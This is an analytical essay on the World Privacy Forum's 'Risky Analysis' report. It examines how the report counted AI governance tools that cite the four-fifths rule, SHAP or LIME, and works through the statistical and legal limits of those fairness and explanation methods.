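# The World Privacy Forum's "Risky Analysis" report and its critique of fairness and explainability measures in AI governance tools

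## What did the report examine, and how did it arrive at 38%?

Governments and international bodies publish questionnaires, checklists and software for checking AI systems for bias, opacity and other risks. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit that works on privacy and data governance, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), which examined 18 of these tools in detail. Seven of the 18, or "more than 38%", refer to or contain fairness measures or explanation methods that researchers had criticised.

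### What counts as an AI governance tool

Officials tend to label all the instruments Kaye and Dixon studied "AI tools" or "AI toolkits", so the report uses its own term, "AI governance tool". The term covers any socio-technical instrument (one that involves people and institutions as well as code) for mapping, measuring or managing an AI system and its risks, so long as it helps put "trustworthy AI" into practice. Trustworthy AI here means aims such as fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, which are found in documents like the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). The definition excludes statutes, regulations and common law.

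The remaining tools vary widely. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal institutions must complete, and each answer carries points. In 2022, the immigration department assessed a system for sorting visitor applications. It answered "yes" to a question about replacing human decisions that require judgement, which added four points. The system was rated level 2, or moderate impact. The level determines which safeguards an agency must adopt, such as peer review or a human role in the decision.

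AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is software that a company downloads and runs on its own machines to test its model for fairness, robustness and explainability, alongside a checklist of processes. The OECD's catalogue is a public collection to which developers and third parties submit tools and metrics, from bias-auditing code to research papers and links to commercial auditing services. Dixon sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's principles, and both authors belong to its network of AI experts, so they had inside knowledge of the organisation they were criticising.

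### How the authors chose their sample

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye said the work began around the end of April 2023. It ended on 31 October, apart from a few minor updates. The authors gathered material from national governments and multilateral organisations, left out corporate tools, and deliberately covered every inhabited region. They describe the result as a limited sample, so 38% is a share of the documents they selected, not an estimate for AI governance tools in general.

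The survey covered more than 30 items. The spreadsheet behind it, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools*, has 38 rows, 18 of which list a tool type such as "practical guidance" or "catalog". The authors judged that those 18 fully met the definition. Many of the others are plainly something else, such as a certificate programme in Morocco, a project to build African language datasets, and a White House executive order.

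Some exclusions are harder to understand. The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques has no tool type and is not among the 18, although Kaye and Dixon describe it as a collection of AI governance tools and note that it features SHAP, one of the methods they were looking for. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which judges algorithms against UNESCO's ethical principles, is also excluded. Kaye and Dixon settled the wording of their definition on 10 November 2023, ten days after the research closed. None of this suggests that they chose what to count to get a particular result, and including the two tools would change the percentage little. Adding the UK portfolio would give 8 of 19, or 42%. Adding UNESCO's assessment as well, for which they record none of the criticised methods, would give 8 of 20, or 40%.

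For the other half of the work, Kaye and Dixon read research published between 2017 and 2023 on fairness and explainability tools and interviewed people in the field. The report names 14 sources, including Lizzie Kumar, a computer scientist who co-wrote two of the critical papers on SHAP, and Tim Miller, a professor of AI who told them that LIME, another explanation method, is unstable. Cristina Pombo Rivera of the Inter-American Development Bank was both a source and a reviewer of the report, though her bank's toolkit is one of the seven. Kaye and Dixon give no search terms or selection rules for the literature. They used it to decide which methods deserved suspicion and did not systematically review everything written for and against those methods.

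### What "off-label" means

That reading produced three things to look for: SHAP, LIME, and fairness measures built on the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. SHAP and LIME are both meant to show which inputs drove a model's output. "Risky Analysis" calls the uses it objects to "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context".

"Off-label" comes from medicine, where it describes prescribing a drug for a purpose other than the approved one. Kaye and Dixon apply it to a technology made for one context and used in another. An off-label prescription can be sound, and according to a passage they quote from the medical literature, the danger is greatest when such a use "lacks a solid evidentiary basis". Showing that an off-label method fails in its new setting therefore takes a separate argument.

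The term "off-label" fits the four-fifths rule well, at least when guidance for banks in Singapore uses a rule written for American employers. It fits SHAP and LIME badly. Researchers introduced LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017 to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, and the governance tools propose using them for that purpose. Kaye and Dixon point out that the Shapley value, the mathematical idea behind SHAP, began in game theory in 1951 and now serves "another purpose entirely", but many sound statistical methods are used outside the field where they began. Their main complaint is that SHAP and LIME can mislead when the model is complex, and "unsuitable" describes that problem better. The summary table in their appendix still puts all the methods under the single heading "off-label".

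### The count

A tool counts as one of the seven if it "mentions, recommends, or incorporates" at least one of the methods. Kaye and Dixon looked for SHAP and LIME by name, or for Shapley values. For the four-fifths rule, they looked for the rule itself, its 80% threshold, or one of three software packages (Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing). They treat a package's name as a sign of the rule because each package contains a measure with the 80% threshold or draws on research that uses one. The seven tools make up 38.9% of the 18 examined.

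The table below gives the seven as Kaye and Dixon describe them.

| Publisher and tool | Explanation methods | Fairness measures | How they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra, Chile's procurement agency: bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | None | LIME is one of several suggested techniques |
| Inter-American Development Bank: fAIr LAC in a box | Shapley values | None in the authors' table | A handbook discusses them for neural networks and includes a detailed workbook section |
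| NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy body: Responsible AI, Part 1 | SHAP, LIME | None | Brief mention |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore: Veritas, guidance and code for financial firms | SHAP, LIME | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 | The packages appear as common tools and the rule as a measure of disparate impact; an earlier document offers SHAP or LIME as options, with a warning |
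| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: AI Verify | SHAP | AI Fairness 360 | SHAP runs as a plug-in; the 2022 pilot package included AI Fairness 360 |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO): AI accountability framework | None | AI Fairness 360 | The package is an example of guidance |
| OECD: catalogue of tools and metrics | SHAP, LIME and related methods | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, BlackBoxAuditing | 15 catalogue entries |

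Six of the seven qualify through explanation methods and four through fairness measures, with three qualifying both ways. The two halves of the critique therefore carry very different weight in the headline figure. Someone who rejected everything Kaye and Dixon say about the four-fifths rule would lose only the GAO framework, and the share would fall to 6 of 18, or 33%. Someone who thought SHAP and LIME acceptable would be left with four tools, or 22%. (The table slightly understates the fairness side. In their main text the authors note that a case study in the Inter-American Development Bank's collection uses Aequitas, yet the bank's row omits it. The total stays at seven either way.)

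The fairness half of the finding is also more indirect. Only one of the 18 tools, Veritas, appears to name the four-fifths rule. The most indirect case is the GAO's framework, which cites AI Fairness 360 as an example of "guidance on incorporating ethical principles". AI Fairness 360 is a package of several algorithms, including the Disparate Impact Remover, which draws on a 2015 paper that generalises the 80% threshold. An official who followed the GAO's reference would have to open the package and pick that algorithm before the rule had any effect. AI Verify, by contrast, includes SHAP in the government's own testing software. The GAO's framework and AI Verify each count as one of the seven tools.

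By Kaye and Dixon's own descriptions, the clearest cases of a tool merely mentioning a method are the GAO's citation and the NITI Aayog paper's passing reference. Excluding both leaves 5 of 18 tools, or 28%. Counting only the tools that give users a method or direct them to it as a resource leaves 3 of 18, or 17%: the development bank's workbook, AI Verify and the OECD catalogue. If the publisher's own software must run the method, the descriptions clearly support counting only AI Verify, or under 6%. Because the sample is so small, adding or removing one tool changes the result by five or six percentage points.

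The strictest of these tests is probably too strict, because naming a method in an official document can steer people who have no other guide. A line in Chile's standard bidding terms may influence what vendors build more than a page of discussion elsewhere. But counting mentions is an odd way to identify problems, because it includes warnings too. The earlier Veritas document cautions that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques "may themselves introduce bias", but this makes no difference to how Veritas is counted.

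The 38% figure is also distorted downward, because a document that names no technical method can't be one of the seven, however thin its advice. The 18 include the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Kaye and Dixon say recommends no technical methods, and Dubai's self-assessment, which asks users to agree or disagree with general statements about their system. Neither could plausibly have failed this test. Among tools that name particular methods, the share naming SHAP, LIME or a four-fifths measure must be higher than 38%, and that share may be more useful to anyone worried about which techniques officials choose. Kaye and Dixon's comparison chart has a column for tools that name specific metrics or software, but they did not calculate the share among those tools.

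### Figures that do not quite agree

Kaye and Dixon write in the findings that at least 12 entries in the OECD catalogue involve the criticised fairness and explanation measures, but they list 15 in the appendix. Fifteen is the right figure for all the methods together, because 12 entries involve SHAP, LIME or another Shapley-based method and three more are the fairness packages. They do not say how many entries the catalogue held, so readers cannot tell whether 15 is a large part of it. The whole catalogue counts as one tool in the 38%, with the same weight as the brief mention in the Indian paper.

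The report also miscounts the national tools that refer to SHAP or LIME. Kaye and Dixon write that six tools "from national governments" do so, and then add the catalogue of a multilateral organisation, the OECD, as a further case. Their supporting note lists only four national tools, from Chile, India and two Singaporean agencies. The other two are the Inter-American Development Bank's collection and the OECD catalogue, so the sentence counts that catalogue twice. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, repeated the figure as six tools used by national governments.

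### What the 38% supports

Later accounts stated the finding more strongly. Andrews wrote that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", and VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* described the techniques in them as "problematic or ineffective". Kaye, who wrote the report with Dixon, contributed to this. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye, 2024), a summary with the same title as the full report, put the result under the heading of "faulty AI fixes". Kaye also used that phrase in an interview with Hendrix, but later in the interview described the tools more exactly, as ones that mentioned SHAP or LIME, or suggested using them or automated versions of the 80% rule. Kaye and Dixon did not run any of the 18 tools to see whether they gave bad results.

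The count shows that by late 2023, official guidance on several continents included methods with a substantial critical literature, sometimes as working software and sometimes only as a name in a list. This is good evidence that publishers should check what they pass on. The count doesn't show that a governance tool harmed anyone, or how often people apply the methods. Kaye told Andrews that the researchers did not know enough about Veritas, the one tool that names the four-fifths rule, to say how much the reference affected the way it works. Kaye later discussed the use of such tools in a podcast episode, Privacy on the Ground's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*.

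## Does the four-fifths rule measure fairness outside US hiring?

The four-fifths rule divides one group's selection rate by another's, a calculation that works as well for loans or school places as for jobs. The cut-off of 0.8 is harder to justify outside US hiring, because US agencies chose it to decide which employers to examine more closely. Even in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 does not establish discrimination.

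### The rule in its own setting

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted jointly. The EEOC enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact.

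A gap in selection rates too small to breach the four-fifths threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance, or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if it passes, they usually take no action over its separate stages. A fairness toolkit measures one model, which in hiring may be only one of those stages.

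*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes three steps in a disparate-impact lawsuit. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, describes the last step similarly in its primer on the opinion.

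The four-fifths rule is relevant only to the first step. Even there, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). That step also requires choosing a population for comparison. For firefighters who serve Brooklyn, it could be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

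A selection ratio below four-fifths does not by itself show that an employer would lose a disparate-impact case, as the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* illustrates. The city of New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam that minority candidates had passed at about half the white rate, far below four-fifths. The Court still held that the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, and that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

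### The guidelines in 2026

The US government is now abandoning disparate impact, the legal framework that the rule belongs to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan still lists AI in hiring as a priority, but the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the order makes it difficult to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, arguing that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination.

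On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Its technical criticism focused mainly on the validation studies employers use to show that a test measures something relevant to the job. The office counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study. It did not discuss the 0.8 cut-off. Under its reading of Title VII, an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

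The opinion repealed nothing and describes the guidelines as "still in effect". The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to them in an interim rule that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC said other agencies could keep using the guidelines. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

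Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, said that private plaintiffs can still sue and that courts continue to cite the guidelines. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. But a publisher outside the United States who cites 0.8 as an established legal standard is relying on legal authority that was always narrow and is now shrinking.

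### What the ratio can miss

The ratio also has faults that have nothing to do with American law. The table applies the four-fifths test to four sets of figures.

| Outcome counted | Group rates | Lower rate divided by higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | Fail |
| Rejection, same people | 50% and 62% | 0.81 | Pass |
| Selection, 10,000 people in each group | 50% and 42% | 0.84 | Pass |
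| Selection, 4 people and 8 people | 2 of 4 and 3 of 8 | 0.75 | Fail |

The first two rows describe the same decisions. Choosing between them causes little trouble in hiring, since the guidelines specify selection and most applicants want the job. Elsewhere, the choice can determine whether a system passes. If a bank's fraud model flags 2% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio of the flagging rates is 0.5, which is well below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio of the rates of not being flagged (96% and 98%) is 0.98, which passes. The four-fifths rule doesn't specify which ratio a bank should use, so someone has to decide.

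In the third row, the lower-rate group has 800 fewer successes than it would have had at the other group's rate. That row passes the four-fifths rule, even though the gap is about 11 standard errors and chance is not a credible explanation. The fourth row fails, but selecting one more person from the larger group would make the rates equal.

The four-fifths rule often gives false alarms in small samples. If two groups have ten applicants each, and every applicant has the same 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this almost never happens. Philip Roth and colleagues warned of these false alarms in 2006, after simulating the rule. The guidelines' caveats cover both small samples and large significant gaps, so these problems come mostly from using the ratio alone, as software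 tends to present it.

### How the rule became code

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues adapted the rule to data sets in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes is 80% or less of the majority group's rate.

Deleting the race column does not prevent this, because other columns, such as postcode, can reveal a person's race. Feldman and colleagues therefore asked how well someone could guess a person's group from the remaining data. They measured the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives a rate of 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 0.

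The 80% threshold can be linked to the balanced error rate by treating each decision as a guess that everyone selected is in the majority and everyone rejected is in the minority. The guess is wrong for the rejected share of the majority, 1 − *p*₁, and the selected share of the minority, *p*₀. The balanced error rate is the average of these two shares, (1 − *p*₁ + *p*₀)/2. If the ratio *p*₀/*p*₁ is 0.8 or less, *p*₁ is at least 1.25 × *p*₀, and the error rate can be no higher than 1/2 − *p*₀/8. With selection rates of 50% for the majority and 38% for the minority, the error rate is 0.44 and the limit is 0.4525.

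If nobody could guess group membership from the data with an error rate as low as the limit, no model using only those data could fail the test at that selection rate. This is what "certifying" means in the paper's title. In practice, an auditor can try only some of the possible ways of guessing, so a certificate is only as reliable as the best one tried.

The "removing" part changes the data. Suppose three majority applicants score 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and three minority applicants score 40, 50 and 60. The repair matches people by rank within their group and gives each matched pair a common score. If that score is the midpoint, both groups end up with 50, 60 and 70. An applicant's group can no longer be inferred from the score, and the order within each group is unchanged. But of the two applicants who began with 60, the one from the majority group now has 50 and the one from the minority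 group has 70. A partial repair moves everyone only some of the way. At half strength, those two would have 55 and 65.

Whether this is fair depends on why the scores differed. The repair may correct an error if the test understates the ability of minority applicants, but it discards useful information if the test is accurate. The method also repairs each column separately, so a combination of repaired columns may still reveal an applicant's group.

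In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex. An employer who adjusted scores this way to meet the four-fifths ratio could break discrimination law, even though the ratio comes from guidelines for complying with that law.

### What the definition left out

Watkins and colleagues compare Feldman's definition of disparate impact with the sentence in the guidelines. The guidelines describe evidence that agencies would generally take into account, whereas Feldman turns it into a definition. Feldman's version covers any favourable outcome instead of selection for a job, and any attribute with two values instead of race, sex and ethnic groups. It uses the majority group as the basis for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate. It also treats the rows of the data set as the population for comparison, although parties to a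 lawsuit may argue at length about what that population should be.

Some of these changes alter the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of a majority group, 60% of one minority and 45% of another. Under the guidelines, each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, 60%, so the second minority has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. If its rate is divided by the majority's instead, the ratio is 0.9 and it passes. A two-value attribute requires combining the two minorities into a single group. If they are equal in size, their joint rate is 52.5%, which is higher than the majority's and hides the second minority's lower rate.

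Watkins and colleagues suggest a better formula, which divides every group's rate by the highest rate and reports the lowest result. They still object to calling this measure "disparate impact" because the legal term covers the employer's justification and the search for alternatives as well as the statistics. Users who see the term may also think the software has reached a legal conclusion.

In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues had named a more general form of this mistake the "portability trap", which is assuming that a technical solution designed for one social setting will work in another. A hiring ratio depends on facts about hiring, such as who applied and whether they wanted the job. A hospital that uses a model to choose patients for extra care has to consider who is ill, and equal selection rates could be wrong if one group is sicker than the other.

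Watkins and colleagues make a very strong case against the name, but they do less to show that the ratio harms anyone when it appears under a plainer one. They also leave out how regulators use the rule to focus on courts. Two of the three worked at Parity, an AI-auditing company. Watkins and colleagues thank Rumman Chowdhury, whom Kaye and Dixon list as a source, for comments on a draft, so the two critiques are not wholly independent.

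### What the toolkits do with 0.8

The three packages that Kaye and Dixon searched for differ a good deal in how closely they follow the rule.

Aequitas came closest to enforcing the cut-off when Watkins and colleagues examined it in February 2022. Its main example treated any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and its report gave a "pass" to results in that range. It applied this test even to measures that the guidelines do not mention, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who should not be flagged. Under this test, false positive rates of 10% and 13% for two groups fail because their ratio is 1.3, while rates of 40% and 48% pass with a ratio of 1.2, even though the gap in percentage points is more than twice as large.

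AI Fairness 360 presented the threshold as advice. Watkins and colleagues found it in an interactive tutorial and in a worked example on medical spending, where the documentation described the range from 0.8 to 1.25 as "typically desired" for fair predictions. The package's Disparate Impact Remover, the repair method described above, lets the user choose a repair level from 0 to 1 and does not target a ratio of 0.8.

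BlackBoxAuditing uses the same repair to estimate how far a model relies on each feature, directly or through other features. It hides the information in one feature at a time and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. This requires no 80% threshold, so a reference to BlackBoxAuditing is weak evidence that a governance tool promotes the four-fifths rule, while a reference to Aequitas is fairly good evidence.

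The four-fifths rule has been described misleadingly even in hiring, its original field. The documentation for Audit-AI, a package from the assessment company pymetrics, called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The guidelines contain no such requirement, and regulators use the ratio as a screen. Manish Raghavan and colleagues studied the public disclosures of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, and some of those that explained how they tested for bias used the four-fifths rule.

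### The case for keeping a ratio

A selection-rate ratio is easy to calculate and understand. It requires only each person's outcome and group, so an outsider can compute it without seeing the model or knowing which decisions were correct. A low ratio can justify a closer look in lending or housing for the same reason as in hiring.

New York City began enforcing its hiring-audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers that used automated hiring tools had to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary that included impact ratios. The city's rules set no minimum acceptable ratio, so readers could judge the disparity themselves, though they would still need the size of each group to tell a real gap from noise.

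Discouraging such checks has a downside, because a crude ratio is an improvement for an employer that would otherwise measure nothing. After the Justice Department's opinion, the law firm Reed Smith warned in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* that employers might be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations even though they could still face lawsuits.

The toolkits also offer much more than this ratio. AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, for example, both compare error rates between groups, so an official who recommends either package does not commit anyone to the 80% test. Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, for calling its measure a selection rate ratio, suggesting no threshold and warning about portability. They cite at least 600,000 downloads of fairness toolkits as a reason for concern, but this evidence is weaker because about 390,000 of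 those downloads were of Fairlearn.

People may still use the threshold when a tool leaves it out. Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who looked for a recommended cut-off in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

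## Can SHAP and LIME show why a model decided as it did?

SHAP and LIME can partly show why a model decided as it did. LIME estimates how the model's output changes for cases similar to the one being explained, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a fixed rule. Engineers find both useful for spotting faults in a model. But neither reliably shows a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, and two models that work differently can produce identical SHAP scores.

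### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for models too complex to read directly. It requires only the ability to send a model inputs and see the outputs. Suppose a model has labelled an online post as being about atheism. LIME explains the label in five steps:

1. Treat the post as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent.
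2. Make many altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Get the model's output for each copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few words, to the outputs, with the closest copies counting most. A word with a large positive coefficient pushed the output towards "atheism".

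Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations of the same case. Kaye and Dixon write that a second explanation "will be different", which is too strong, because software that reuses the same random seed gives the same explanation. Using more copies also shrinks the differences between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", although *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty that users should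 not overlook. Using more copies doesn't help with choosing *σ*, which sets how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes. If the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the original case, no weighted sum will fit it well. LIME can measure the fit, and its inventors suggest showing users that figure.

### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. The players are the model's features (its inputs), and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the output to expect from someone who knows only the features in the set *S*. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

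*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds when it joins *S*. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average amount that a feature adds, across all orders.

The scores explain the gap between the model's average output and its output for one case. Kaye and Dixon give an example from a model of California housing, in which the age of the houses in an area scores −0.22 and median income scores +0.92.

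Lundberg and Lee defend this rule with a proof that, among methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or last condition. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to similar methods, but it assumes that one number per feature is the right form for an explanation.

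### Different models, identical scores

Suppose a lender has two models that use only two inputs, whether an applicant has a job and whether they have a guarantor. The table shows each model's outputs, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

| What the applicant has | Model that requires both | Model that accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 1 |
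| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we compare an applicant who has both a job and a guarantor with someone who has neither, we can add the two features in either order. In the model that requires both, the job contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second, so its average is 0.5. In the model that accepts either, the job contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, which also averages 0.5. The guarantor scores 0.5 in each model too. But if the applicant loses her guarantor, the model that requires both will reject her, while the model that accepts either will still approve her.

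A rejected applicant has the same problem. If she has neither a job nor a guarantor and is compared with someone who has both, each missing item scores −0.5 in both models. One lender would approve her if she found a job, while the other would also require a guarantor. The scores are correct Shapley values, but she cannot tell from them what to change.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a more troubling example, an imaginary admissions model that admits only men to one department and only women to the other. When the model rejects a woman, her gender and department both score 0, even though a man who applied to the same department would get in. Her gender adds 1 to the output when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known, so the two effects cancel out. The paper proposes a "residual" that measures how far a feature's effect depends on other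 features. A large residual is a sign that the feature's score can be misleading. Computing the residual exactly is practical only for models with up to about 20 or 30 features.

Kaye and Dixon blame misleading explanations on the way both methods approximate a complex model with a linear one. LIME normally does this, although it can also use other simple models, such as decision trees. The criticism is only partly true of SHAP. A SHAP explanation is a sum of one score per feature, and one version of the algorithm finds those scores by linear regression. But the scores are calculated from the original model's outputs, that model need not be linear, and the exact scores always add up to its output for the case being explained. The sum can be wrong for other combinations of features. For example, two scores of 0.5 imply an output of 0.5 for an applicant with only a job, but one lender's model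 gives 0 and the other gives 1.

### What it means to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in plausible values and averages the results. The interventional approach draws those values without regard to the known features, while the conditional approach draws only values that fit them.

The choice between the interventional and conditional approaches can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a model's output is an applicant's income score, and the model ignores a neighbourhood score that has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Both scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and the same spread, and the applicant has 1 on each. The interventional approach gives 1 to income and 0 to neighbourhood. The conditional approach gives 0.6 to income and 0.4 to neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood score helps predict income. An engineer might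 call the 0.4 a mistake, but an auditor looking for stand-ins for race might want to see it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the interventional and conditional approaches a "catch-22". The interventional approach tests the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model learned nothing about such people in training, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation. The conditional approach avoids this but requires estimating how every set of features relates to the rest, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) found that those estimates were least precise for unusual cases with every estimation method tested. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally,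 but their general-purpose algorithm assumes that features are independent, which makes it interventional in practice.

Duplicate features cause another problem for the conditional approach. Suppose the lender that requires both a job and a guarantor records the guarantor in two columns. Knowing either column is as good as knowing both, so the job's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and each guarantor column gets 0.17, even though the model's decisions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if only one of them counted a sensitive feature and its exact proxy separately.

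### How people use the scores

In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues also question whether Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have either of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues say this preference conflicts with dividing credit among all three conditions. The conflict is milder than they suggest, since SHAP gives the temperature 0.67 and each mutation 0.17 for a beetle that meets all three conditions, compared with one that meets none. Their stronger objection is that no standard procedure turns the scores into a judgement about whether a model is acceptable, so users fall back on intuition.

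For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in a data set on income. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. Eleven other data scientists then examined a model of the data, using either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read the model itself. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A government's recommendation can probably reassure data scientists too.

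Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident in the model, but few people in any group voiced suspicions, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model.

Kaye and Dixon cite this study as evidence about users of SHAP, but 100 of the 197 participants used the GAM, and they over-trusted their tool too. The GAM users did, however, read the charts more accurately than the SHAP users and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. The study is therefore good evidence both that the choice of method matters and that a better method does not eliminate over-trust.

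Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 worked in teams that did not use explanation tools, so the findings about use rest on some 30 people in about 20 organisations. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may not be typical. Shapley values were the most common way of scoring features. Engineers checking their own models were the main users of explanations, and few organisations showed them to the people their models affected.

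### When the explainer has something to defend

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that methods like SHAP and LIME can help an engineer debug a model but are unsuitable for a bank explaining a refusal to a customer. The engineer wants to find the model's faults, while the bank may prefer not to reveal any.

Their main reason is that a complex model has no single true explanation to check against. They applied four methods to one person's result from one model with 12 features, and the methods disagreed about which features mattered most. Explanations can also vary between models. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard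 to tell from those of a model trained on random labels. A customer has little reason to trust an explanation when the bank chooses which question it addresses, even if defenders can fairly reply that different methods address different questions. Other researchers have shown that explanations can also be deliberately designed to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator with access to a bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That seems right for detecting bias, because testing its decisions on many applicants can reveal a pattern that no explanation of a single refusal would show.

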